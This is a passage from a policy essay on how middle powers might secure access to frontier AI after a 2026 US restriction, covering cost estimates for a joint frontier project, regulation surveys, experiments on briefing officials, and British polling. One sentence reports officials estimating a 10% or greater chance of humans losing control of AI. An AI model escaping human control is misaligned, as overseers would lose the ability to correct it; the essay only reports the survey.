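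The hedge also assumes that somebody will keep publishing models this close to the frontier. The Chinese government could stop its companies from doing so, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Leicht, speaking to 80,000 Hours, doubted that the US would welcome free models about four months behind the frontier, because terrorists could use them and American companies would have only about four months to sell their own models before free ones caught up. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights. Governments also need enough hardware to run the models, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

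### National and pooled models

Governments that want more than a hedge can try to train their own models. The EU's plan for four or five "gigafactories" shows how hard this is to do at scale. Each would have about 100,000 AI chips, so together they would have fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one American site, Colossus 2. Building at home also doesn't remove dependence on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

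Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a national developer can damage policy even if it costs little. Ministers who have funded one can answer every alarming development by saying that the national project is dealing with it. They may also tax or regulate the alternatives to push public bodies and firms into using the national developer's weaker products.

Pooling resources is meant to solve the problem of scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a joint frontier project. It projected that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, and estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute. Brookings likewise argues that middle powers can preserve some choice between the United States and China only by acting together.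 Both proposals assume that governments will hand control of a strategic asset to a group whose members may later fall out.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these is worth buying depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), describes four scenarios. They combine the speed of progress at the frontier with the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

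Fast progress with a large gap produces what the paper calls Chokepoint World. A few American companies build systems that nobody can easily copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output. The US government then has the ability to restrict access and a reason to do so. Allied governments might get some access through a tiered system, but the public would have very little access to the most powerful models. Middle powers would do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to exclude them.

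The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their names suggest where they fit in the grid. Tiered Access would combine a large gap with slower progress, which leaves more time to negotiate. In Transform or Die, progress would be fast but good models would be cheap, so the danger would be adapting too slowly. Adopt for Advantage would be the mildest case, with slower progress and a small gap.

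Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage in almost every future, and think it is most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet it had to make before the result was clear.

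This is useful advice for a cabinet that cannot judge between forecasts, with two reservations. ASML's experience suggests that leverage is worth much less to one country than to a coalition, and no such coalition exists yet. The grid also doesn't account for whether the United States will be a reliable supplier. A large frontier premium is much less threatening if the United States keeps selling to its allies, and the most expensive proposal assumes that they cannot count on this.

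### The $500 billion project

In *The Moonshot*, published just after the June 2026 cut-off, Leicht (2026) works out what it would take for allied democracies to build their own frontier model. He starts from the premises that the best systems confer a decisive advantage and that no ally can rely on the United States to supply them. If both are true, he argues, a country needs its own frontier developer, and a fallback model is not enough.

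His total is about $500 billion over four years, made up as follows.

| Item | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300bn | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political protection | $80bn | Help with electricity prices, and payments to host regions and people whom the project harms |
| Staff | $65bn | About 7 founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, including compensation for shares they give up |
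| Existing companies | $25bn | Teams and technology from roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Temporary computing | $25bn | Rented capacity and government supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | $13bn | Running costs, grid improvements and new generation |
| American coding agents | $3bn | AI programming tools for the first 18 months |

These items total $486–511 billion. Leicht admits that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be far off. Woodward and Rogoyski's prices allow a rough check on the largest item, the data centres. At nearly $40 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $200–240 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski also price a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3–5 billion, so thirty clusters would cost $90–150 billion. Leicht deliberately adds a premium for inexperience and a crowded market, but the comparison suggests that the data centres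 could cost much less than he estimates.

Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. In 2025 their combined GDP was very roughly $25 trillion and their combined defence spending roughly $500 billion, so the project would take about 0.5% of their GDP each year and equal a quarter of their defence spending. If they split the bill in proportion to GDP, Canada would owe a little over $11 billion a year. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would raise combined GDP to about $35 trillion and defence spending to about $700 billion. The project would then take less than 0.4% of GDP and equal about 18% of defence spending. But Leicht doubts that those three would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

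He told Reed to expect the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. On that basis, a coalition that started in December 2026, six months after the estimate, would need $600 billion. If it started in June 2027, it would need $700 billion, or $175 billion a year, equal to 35% of the founding members' defence spending. The rule is as rough as the estimate, but it is plausible that the price would rise with delay. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI research showing that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020.

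### Why treasuries would refuse

The sum is affordable. Leicht compares it to special debt packages that Germany has taken on alone, and a coalition would share this cost. The treasuries would also own the resulting company and could later sell part of it. He still expects the treasuries to refuse, and not only because the business case is missing.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht says that reaching the frontier would help for about three months. The project would then have to compete with American companies that already have products and customers. Governments would probably have to keep subsidising it, and perhaps pressure their own firms to buy from it.

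The project would also depend on the United States, the supplier it was meant to replace. It needs American chips and, at first, American coding agents, which already do much of the work in leading AI laboratories. Washington restricted a model because of its hacking ability, so it is unlikely to approve the sale of 3 million chips to people who intend to build another. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold EUV machines and raw materials, in the hope that Nvidia, which relies on these supplies and wants more customers, would lobby on its behalf. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it uses up leverage that could otherwise have secured access to American models.

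A partner might also leave. Washington could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls, so Leicht wants members to commit most of the money and staff irrevocably. This is probably the hardest condition for a finance ministry to accept, since it would normally pay in stages and stop if the results were poor. Leicht also argues that a smaller version would not work as a compromise, because a developer that trails the frontier is of little use if Washington restricts access to the frontier and hardly necessary if it does not.

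Leicht himself concludes that the project will not happen, and says readers may take the essay either as a plan or as showing that the idea is absurd. guywj fears the essay will become an argument for doing nothing, because it makes every cheaper step look pointless.

### How much is the frontier worth?

Several analysts dispute the premise that the best models will stay far enough ahead to justify such sums. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible AI markets, and in two of them models become interchangeable commodities. In one, training also becomes cheap and models resemble generic medicines. In the other, they resemble crude oil, which takes a very large company to extract. A country could change suppliers in either market, although the second would have few of them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), observes that open-source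 models have consistently closed the gap within months, but adds that this may not last as companies try harder to protect their lead.

Leicht replies in *Import Imperatives* that small differences can decide a competition. Financial traders spend heavily to gain microseconds, and a country's cyber defenders may need models as good as the attackers'. But these are special cases, and he admits that not every use will need the best system. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that the premium varies too much between tasks for a single answer. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first often do not need a frontier model, while defence against the most capable attackers might. A government could test which of its own tasks need one before committing large sums, and a testing body is one of the cheaper items on Woodward and Rogoyski's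 list.

Their main conclusion is that independence is out of reach. They find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to its own frontier capability, and they think a country starting from little would waste money by trying. It can control where models run, what data they use and what happens when a supplier disappears. They think a government with a small budget almost certainly gets more protection today from a pound spent on basic cyber security than from one spent on training a model. Their cost figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they accept that June 2026 is a single case. They also concede that a trailing model provides a minimum level of defence but does not make a defender equal to an attacker who has a better one. Like Leicht, they therefore conclude that diplomacy with Washington is still needed.

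### Regulation and limits

Other experts think middle powers should concentrate on the risks of AI. They argue that a government that cannot build frontier models can still set conditions on their sale or press for international limits on the most dangerous ones. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives a reason for pressing for limits. If the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive. Even with a good supply contract, a middle power could then no longer resist the leading state, so it would have more to gain from an agreement that stopped the race. The campaign group ControlAI has made a similar case to legislators.

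Schwab and colleagues examined AI regulation in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, across four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so in most cases authorities can act only after harm has occurred. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

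Leicht thinks this route has largely closed. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's AI Act has been repeatedly delayed, enforcing it against American developers is politically fragile, and no treaty can bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. He recommends that middle powers regulate how people use AI instead. The survey records which rules exist, not whether they change what developers do, so it can't settle whether he is right. But it shows that most of these governments have barely tried to bind developers, so their experience is weak evidence that binding them would fail.

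One key question is whether a developer can follow strict rules in one market and ignore them elsewhere. Data protection law spread from Europe because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and had little reason to maintain a second version. With AI, a developer can often sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Supporters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reply that its safety measures apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

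### How the message blurs

A head of government who consults all these people will receive advice that conflicts in practice. Someone negotiating with Washington for access might offer to loosen regulations that supporters of binding rules want to keep. A coalition could use its chipmaking machines to demand access to American models or to protect a project that would replace them, but Leicht does not think it could do both.

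The advice on timing conflicts too. Leicht's rule is that every six months of delay adds $100 billion to the cost of a place at the front. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Both can be right, because the second figure is for a fixed standard that others will have passed. A treasury official who would rather wait can accurately quote the second figure and leave out the first.

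Experts still disagree, even after the June 2026 cut-off. Different experts have cited it to argue for contracts with stronger guarantees, for storing open-weight models at home, for pooling bottlenecks and for spending $500 billion. The choice is therefore likely to be political, as Haas warned. The digital ministry may prefer a national developer, the foreign ministry closer alignment with Washington, and the finance ministry the proposal that costs least this year.

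Leicht and the Surrey authors both want secure domestic data centres for sensitive work and a fallback model in case access is cut off. A country could begin on both for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, which a single department might find without involving the prime minister. The experts disagree most about choices that only a head of government can make, such as whether to confront Washington, what to concede in return for access, and whether to join a project that costs a quarter as much as the armed forces.

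## Experiments on how lawmakers and officials respond to experts

Before leaders make choices on that scale, someone has to brief and persuade them. A campaign group such as ControlAI can count how many politicians support it after a briefing, but it can't tell how many would have done so anyway. A randomised experiment can estimate this by choosing at random who gets the briefing, then comparing those who got it with those who didn't. Researchers have run such experiments with state legislators, mayors and civil servants, including at least two about AI, but none asked participants to fund a data centre.

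### Emails about AI to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. The six versions of the email either told a story, gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only introduced the think tank. Each type had one version framed around economic and technological competition and one framed around ethics. According to their summary for the London School of Economics, one story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

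The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties.

Their summaries give these gains relative to the control group but omit that group's engagement rate, which determines how large the gains are in absolute terms. If 5% of control offices engaged, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 6.7%, or one more office for every 59 emails. If 1% engaged, it would take about 294 emails to gain one more office.

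A click is also a very weak sign of interest. It takes almost no effort, it may come from an assistant, and it doesn't show whether the legislator changed their mind or voted differently. The experiment, run about a year before ChatGPT appeared, tests whether experts can get a few minutes of an office's time. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more strongly, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. A prime minister's office has plenty of staff, which suggests a stronger response, but by now it has heard a great deal about AI, which suggests a weaker one.

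The result does suggest that experts need not choose between facts and stories, or turn every argument about AI into one about growth. In a newer study, policymakers engaged more with emails about research on substance use when the sender described their own experience of it, according to Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*. Firms whose work stopped in June 2026 could likewise tell ministers what happened to them.

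### Training senior officials

An experiment in Pakistan came closer to measuring buy-in. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned senior civil servants to workshops on AI. The training made them more willing to adopt AI and affected their policymaking, including how much funding they allocated to digitisation. Exposure to activism about the fairness of AI, which the researchers randomised separately, reduced both. On an online platform, members of the public rated trained officials' work more highly, particularly their handling of land disputes.

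*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), the plan registered before the experiment, had three groups of 100 "deputy ministers". One group would learn about the benefits of AI, another would learn about its harms, and the third would get no training. The paper instead describes two overlapping treatments, and this change is a reason to replicate the experiment before relying on its result. Funding digitisation is also very different from funding frontier AI.

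Still, a critical message made officials in Pakistan less willing to spend, which is awkward for the expert community because some of its members want ministers to pay for access while others warn them about harms. Warnings about dangerous capabilities or dependence on American suppliers may have a different effect from activism about fairness. A minister who hears that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous could reasonably decide to buy more of it or less.

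Longer training can have lasting effects. In *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, officials received either a popular book on econometrics, the statistical study of cause and effect, or a self-help book as a placebo. They then attended an intensive workshop, where they watched lectures by the book's authors, summarised each chapter and applied it to their work. Six months later, those given the econometrics book rated quantitative analysis 50% more important. The amount of public money they would pay for randomised trials had risen by 300%, and the amount for studies that show only correlations had halved. Prime ministers won't do training this intensive, but the officials who write their briefings might.

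### Briefings by an insider and by lobbyists

Adam Zelizer briefed lawmakers in person rather than emailing them. As a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern American state legislature. He described the work on a podcast of the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, discussing four randomly chosen bills with each. Each meeting took about 15 minutes and included about a page of research. He could then compare support for a bill among legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not.

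Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that briefings increased cosponsorship, a public declaration of support for a bill, by 60%. The absolute increase seems smaller, as he told the podcast that he had to talk to 20 legislators to convince one. If that means an increase of five percentage points, cosponsorship rose from roughly 8% to 13%. The information could also reduce support. Legislators who heard that one bill had a drafting flaw were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.

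The briefings convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did little to convert opponents, so better information left the legislature more divided. Zelizer repeated the exercise a year later to see whether the effect spread among legislators, who shared offices in pairs. A briefing had about 60% as much effect on the office mate as on the legislator who received it. He attributes much of this to the legislators' assistants, who sat in the same room and talked all day. He warns that the effect would probably spread much less on more prominent or disputed subjects, where legislators already know more.

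One of his bills shows a limit of this kind of persuasion. Students training to be military officers were losing a state scholarship early because their extra classes counted towards a cap, and the bill would have exempted those classes. It would have helped students and the armed forces, and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it, but it failed because it would have cost up to about half a million dollars.

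Later experiments were less encouraging. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions.

The messenger may explain the difference. Zelizer was working for a bipartisan group of legislators and wasn't promoting a client's interests, as legislators expect a lobbyist to do. Nobody randomised the messenger across these experiments, though, and the bills and legislatures may have differed in other ways. Still, the explanation fits Leicht's report that visits from the heads of AI companies made European policymakers more wary, and Haas's view that experts have more lasting influence from a post inside government. This evidence suggests that an AI researcher on the staff of a parliamentary committee would be more likely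 to influence lawmakers than one who visits on behalf of a developer.

### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

Unlike legislators, who can support a bill without having to carry it out, mayors in Brazil run their own governments. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) compares their role to a head of state's because voters elect them directly and they have considerable power over local policy. The researchers ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, with help from the national confederation to which many of the municipalities belong.

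The larger experiment involved 1,818 mayors going to a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The speaker presented several trials in which such letters had increased payment, and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local finance officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the control group, 32% were, and attending the talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, this amounts to roughly one extra municipality sending reminders for every 26 invitations.

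This is the best evidence that telling leaders about research can change what a government does. The effect was still there well over a year after a single talk. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, and both mayors and tax officials had changed their beliefs. Hjort and colleagues concede that some mayors may only have learned that such letters exist, or might have followed the same advice without research behind it.

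However, a reminder letter is among the easiest policies for a government to adopt. It costs very little and brings in revenue, so a finance department has good reason to support it. Hjort and colleagues chose it partly because it was cheap and simple, and they leave open whether information would be enough for expensive policies. The follow-up also fell within one mayoral term, so it does not show whether the letters continued under a new mayor.

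### How officials weigh new evidence

The second Brazilian experiment tested whether politicians value research findings and change their beliefs in response. It involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, who first guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real evaluation in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, participants gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimate towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

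How far should they have moved? Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use a standard formula from Bayesian statistics, which gives each piece of information a weight according to its precision:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds an increase of 5. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is a half and the official's new estimate should be 4. If the study's standard deviation is 2, k falls to a fifth and the new estimate should be only 3.4. The new estimate should also be 3.4 if the study's standard deviation is 1 but the official's was 0.5 at the start.

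Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people, recruited mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only about a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest worked for aid agencies or in research. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw hypothetical study results and then revised their answers. They revised more when the results were better than they expected, and they gave too little weight to how precise the results were. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies. The range of effects they considered likely was also 31% too narrow.

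The three professions had similar biases but different initial beliefs. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did, and with more certainty, although they knew less about the programmes.

Hjort and colleagues also found that mayors responded less to sample size than the formula would suggest, though their calculation was rough. They found little sign that mayors favoured good news. Two studies have therefore found evidence that officials neglect precision, but only one has found evidence that they prefer good news.

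Forecasts of AI progress are very imprecise. An official who ignores their margin of error may give a bold guess as much weight as a careful estimate, whether the guess is that AI will soon transform the economy or that it has reached a plateau. An official who is too certain has the opposite problem and gives new evidence too little weight. This may have been true of the delegates Leicht met in Delhi, who had already decided that a "good enough" model would do.

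Presenting evidence well can help a little. Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. A minister may therefore learn more from hearing that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts than from seeing a score with an error bar. Whether the evidence has to be local is less clear. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred studies from places like their own, but the Brazilian mayors gave no more weight to studies from developing countries than to those from the United States.

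Vivalt and Coville point out that senior leaders, whom they did not test, often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the study. An adviser may therefore make a forecast sound more certain than it is before a prime minister hears it.

### Why cities drop what works

Officials who believe the evidence may still not act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helps governments test small changes. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter, for example about unpaid traffic fines. The cities had helped design the changes, which cost very little, and had already approved them. When the researchers later asked every department involved, the new wording was still in use in only 27% of cases.

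| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result negative / positive but uncertain / clearly positive | 25% / 25% / 30% |
| Smallest third of effects / largest third | 17% / 38% |
| City's contact person had left / still worked there | 19% / 33% |
| Letter or email was new / already existed | 12% / 67% |

The gap between new and existing messages, in the last row, was 55 percentage points, whereas academics and members of such teams had predicted 11. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so somebody only has to change the words. A new letter is sent again only if somebody decides to send it, and in the cities that dropped one, usually nobody did. The cost of paper and postage does not explain the gap, because it was similar for emails.

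Which messages were new was not randomized, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trials themselves. But the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared departments within the same city and controlled for other differences. They also asked city employees what would have helped them adopt a successful change. Employees named priority from decision-makers as a key factor, ahead of money, staff and training, and stronger evidence as among the least helpful. This supports Jones and Baumgartner's view that governments lack attention more than information.

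This implies that a government will find it easier to add AI access to something it already does. It could write guarantees about frontier models into the renewal of a cloud contract, or put them on the agenda of an existing defence agreement. A new agency is harder to start, although Peters and Hogwood's results suggest that once it exists, inertia helps it survive. The row on staff turnover suggests that an official's departure can make even a letter less likely to survive, so a scheme that depends on one enthusiastic minister is vulnerable to that minister leaving.

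### From city halls to prime ministers

Researchers can't repeat the Brazilian experiment on national leaders because there are too few of them. They would need about 720 governments to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 32% to 42% at the usual standard of statistical significance, and the world has fewer than 200 countries. Any estimate of how national leaders respond to experts therefore has to rely partly on evidence from less powerful people making smaller decisions.

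The experiments provide the most evidence on attention, the first of the three tests of buy-in. An email can get some attention, and a briefing from someone trusted can get more. There is some evidence on duration, from Brazil and the American cities, but only for policies that cost almost nothing. Almost the only evidence on cost is the change in digitisation funding in Pakistan. Zelizer's scholarship bill suggests that even a popular idea can fail because of its price, and access to frontier AI would cost thousands of times more.

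Other differences make a prime minister harder to persuade. A Brazilian mayor could tell the finance department to send a letter, whereas a prime minister who wants guaranteed access has to win over several ministries and then reach agreement with Washington. The mayors heard about measured results from other places, but no trial can show what access is worth to Canada, so experts have to offer forecasts and analogies, which a sceptical treasury can counter with its own. A head of government already hears from intelligence agencies, companies and other governments, so another briefing probably adds less than one did for a state legislator who had never heard of the bill.

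The higher stakes could also help the experts. A prime minister has more reason than a state legislator to find out whether a claim about AI is true, and more people to check it. Low success rates also matter less, because even a one-in-twenty chance of changing a decision worth billions would justify many briefings if the advice was good, while the same chance of changing a legislator's mind about a minor bill may not justify the trip.

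Newer research comes closer to measuring what officials would give up for a policy priority, though not yet for AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of 1,100 local Canadian politicians with those of 5,510 constituents and finds that the two groups have systematically different theories of how AI affects firms, consumers and workers, but as a survey it does not test whether anything would change their minds. Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Deputy Ministers*, asked nearly 1,000 senior Pakistani officials to divide a budget between their top two of nine priorities, and varied how much of one they had to give up to get more of the other. Researchers could run a similar exercise with treasury officials in a middle power, asking them to choose between AI access and hospitals after briefing a random half of them on the country's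 dependence. The money would still be imaginary, but the exercise would show whether the briefing changed how much officials were willing to give up.

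## Surveys: where AI ranks among voters and politicians

Voters roughly make that choice between AI and hospitals when pollsters ask what matters most to their country. For its *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), Ipsos telephoned 1,004 British adults and asked them, without reading out a list, to name the most important issue facing Britain and any other important ones. Only 2% mentioned AI or technology, the same share as mentioned council tax and slightly less than mentioned transport. Fewer than one in 200 called it the most important issue.

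### Before and after the June cut-off

Ipsos repeats the question every month, which allows a rough comparison of opinion before and after the American order of 12 June 2026. Interviews for the Ipsos *Issues Index June 2026* ended two days before the order, and those for the *Issues Index July 2026* began on 1 July. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), politicians around the world responded to the order with panic and anxiety, but the Ipsos polls show little sign that voters felt the same. The November figures come from Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026).

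| Share of British adults naming the issue | 7–13 January | 3–10 June | 1–8 July | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 41% | 39% | 43% | 37% |
| Economy | 34% | 37% | 30% | 31% |
| Inflation and prices | 23% | 23% | 22% | 37% |
| NHS | 24% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| Defence, foreign affairs and terrorism | 24% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| AI and technology | 2% | at most 10% | at most 11% | at most 17% |

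The last row gives only upper limits after January because Ipsos' later summaries list just the leading issues, and AI was not among them. Mentions of AI could therefore have tripled in July without appearing. Even then, AI would have ranked below education and crime, which were each mentioned by 11%. Concern about defence and foreign affairs rose by five points between June and July, more than chance would normally produce, but that category covers every war and terrorist threat, so the rise is very weak evidence about concern over AI.

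By November, concern about prices had risen seven points in a month. In October, 70% of Britons expected the Labour government to raise personal taxes, according to Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026). A chancellor who wanted to pay for AI access would have to defend the spending to people who expect to be poorer and rarely mention AI.

### Worried when asked

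The same public does have opinions about AI when asked. The Office for National Statistics (ONS 2026) surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June. It found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% thought it brought more benefits. The share who didn't know fell from 10% to 5%, so more people now have a view. The fieldwork began before the American order and ended after it, so these figures can't show whether the order affected opinion.

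When asked, 38% of Britons say AI does more harm than good, about 19 times the 2% who name it unprompted as an important issue. The true gap in concern is smaller, because prompting raises the figure for almost any issue. In June, 10% of people named housing to Ipsos unprompted, but 52% selected it when the ONS offered a list and let people choose as many issues as they liked. For the NHS the figures were 19% and 78%, and for immigration 39% and 59%. If a list raised AI's figure by the same proportion as it seems to raise housing's, about a tenth of adults would select AI. That is about the same share as selected industrial action (10%) when the ONS asked again in October, compared with 90% for the cost of living.

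Some concern about AI may also appear in polls as concern about unemployment. The share of adults who told the ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. But this concern is about AI's effects at home, and a minister could respond to it by slowing adoption as easily as by securing supply.

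The ONS gave people a definition of AI that mentioned Alexa, face recognition on phones and self-driving cars, so their answers do not measure opinion of frontier models specifically. They named fake news (81%), use of their data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%) as likely harms. Only 4% would trust AI with decisions in government, which is a problem for anyone who wants ministers to lead on adoption. In April, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) found that 48% of 2,000 people would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it, although 43% expected to use it in future and 26% did not.

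Figures from other middle powers are harder to compare. In Canada, YouGov's *What are top issues for Quebecers ahead of the 2026 provincial election?* puts the cost of living, healthcare and housing at the top, but it covers only Quebec. *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2026) cites polls suggesting that three-quarters of Australians worry about AI and job security. Like the ONS's 38%, that figure comes from asking people about AI directly, so it doesn't measure how many would raise the issue themselves.

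Public opinion of AI seems to be getting worse across countries. Ipsos (2026) published a survey of 32 countries in June 2026. In 17 of the 28 countries with comparable figures from the year before, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more scepticism in Europe and North America than in Southeast Asia, and wide gaps between AI experts and the public over jobs, the economy and healthcare. An expert who tells a European minister that AI will transform healthcare is therefore probably contradicting what the minister hears from constituents.

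### What voters would give up

General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people will accept its specific drawbacks. In the 32-country survey, 54% agreed that AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its environmental costs, but people may answer differently when the effects are local. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an American poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. French or Japanese views may differ from American ones, and the two questions differ in more than whether the effects are local. Still, a government that relied on the 32-country figure when choosing a site would be taking a serious risk.

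Public funding for compute and dependence on American firms are harder to poll, because most people have never had to think about them. If asked whether the country should depend less on foreign technology, a large majority will probably agree, since the question mentions no cost. A better question would include a price. The £1bn a year in the earlier insurance example comes to about £35 for each British household. A pollster could ask half the sample whether they would pay £35 a year for guaranteed access to the best AI, and the other half whether they would pay the same amount for hospitals. The pollster could then repeat the exercise with a nearby data centre in place of the £35. The answers would be more useful to a treasury than another poll on whether AI is good for humanity.

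Experts start with some public goodwill. In a 2025/26 survey by Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, 73% of adults agreed that scientists should take an active role in policy debates. But ministers dealing with AI have to choose between scientists who disagree, and the survey respondents did not face that choice.

### Members of parliament

Polls of MPs come closer to measuring what decision-makers think. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out for a network of AI policy professionals, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. This is some of the most direct evidence for Leicht's awareness gap, but it is more than three years old and measures confidence rather than knowledge. An MP who has read enough about AI to be puzzled by it might report less understanding than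 one who believes it has reached a plateau.

Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports another YouGov poll for Appraise, in which 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and their trust in AI varied widely by use. Their discomfort resembles the public's fear of fake news. It suggests that many MPs first encounter AI as a problem of regulating content, which leads to different laws and a different department from the problem of access.

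These polls usually reach about 100 of the 650 MPs, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, even if the sample is random. The sponsors often have an interest in the subject. For example, the consultancy Teneo had Yonder survey 102 MPs early in 2026 for *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), its report on how to win the argument about AI. The bigger limitation is that most MPs don't decide on access deals. A random sample of 100 would contain three or four cabinet ministers, and ministers are probably less likely than backbenchers to fill in a questionnaire.

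American surveys of people closer to national security find more alarm. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a survey in which dozens of respondents put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher (*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of those surveyed worked or had worked for the Defense Department. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations found that almost all the foreign policy experts it surveyed thought governments were failing to keep pace (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). They also agreed that the future of frontier capabilities was highly uncertain, which a finance minister could cite as a reason to wait.

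### What governments say in interviews

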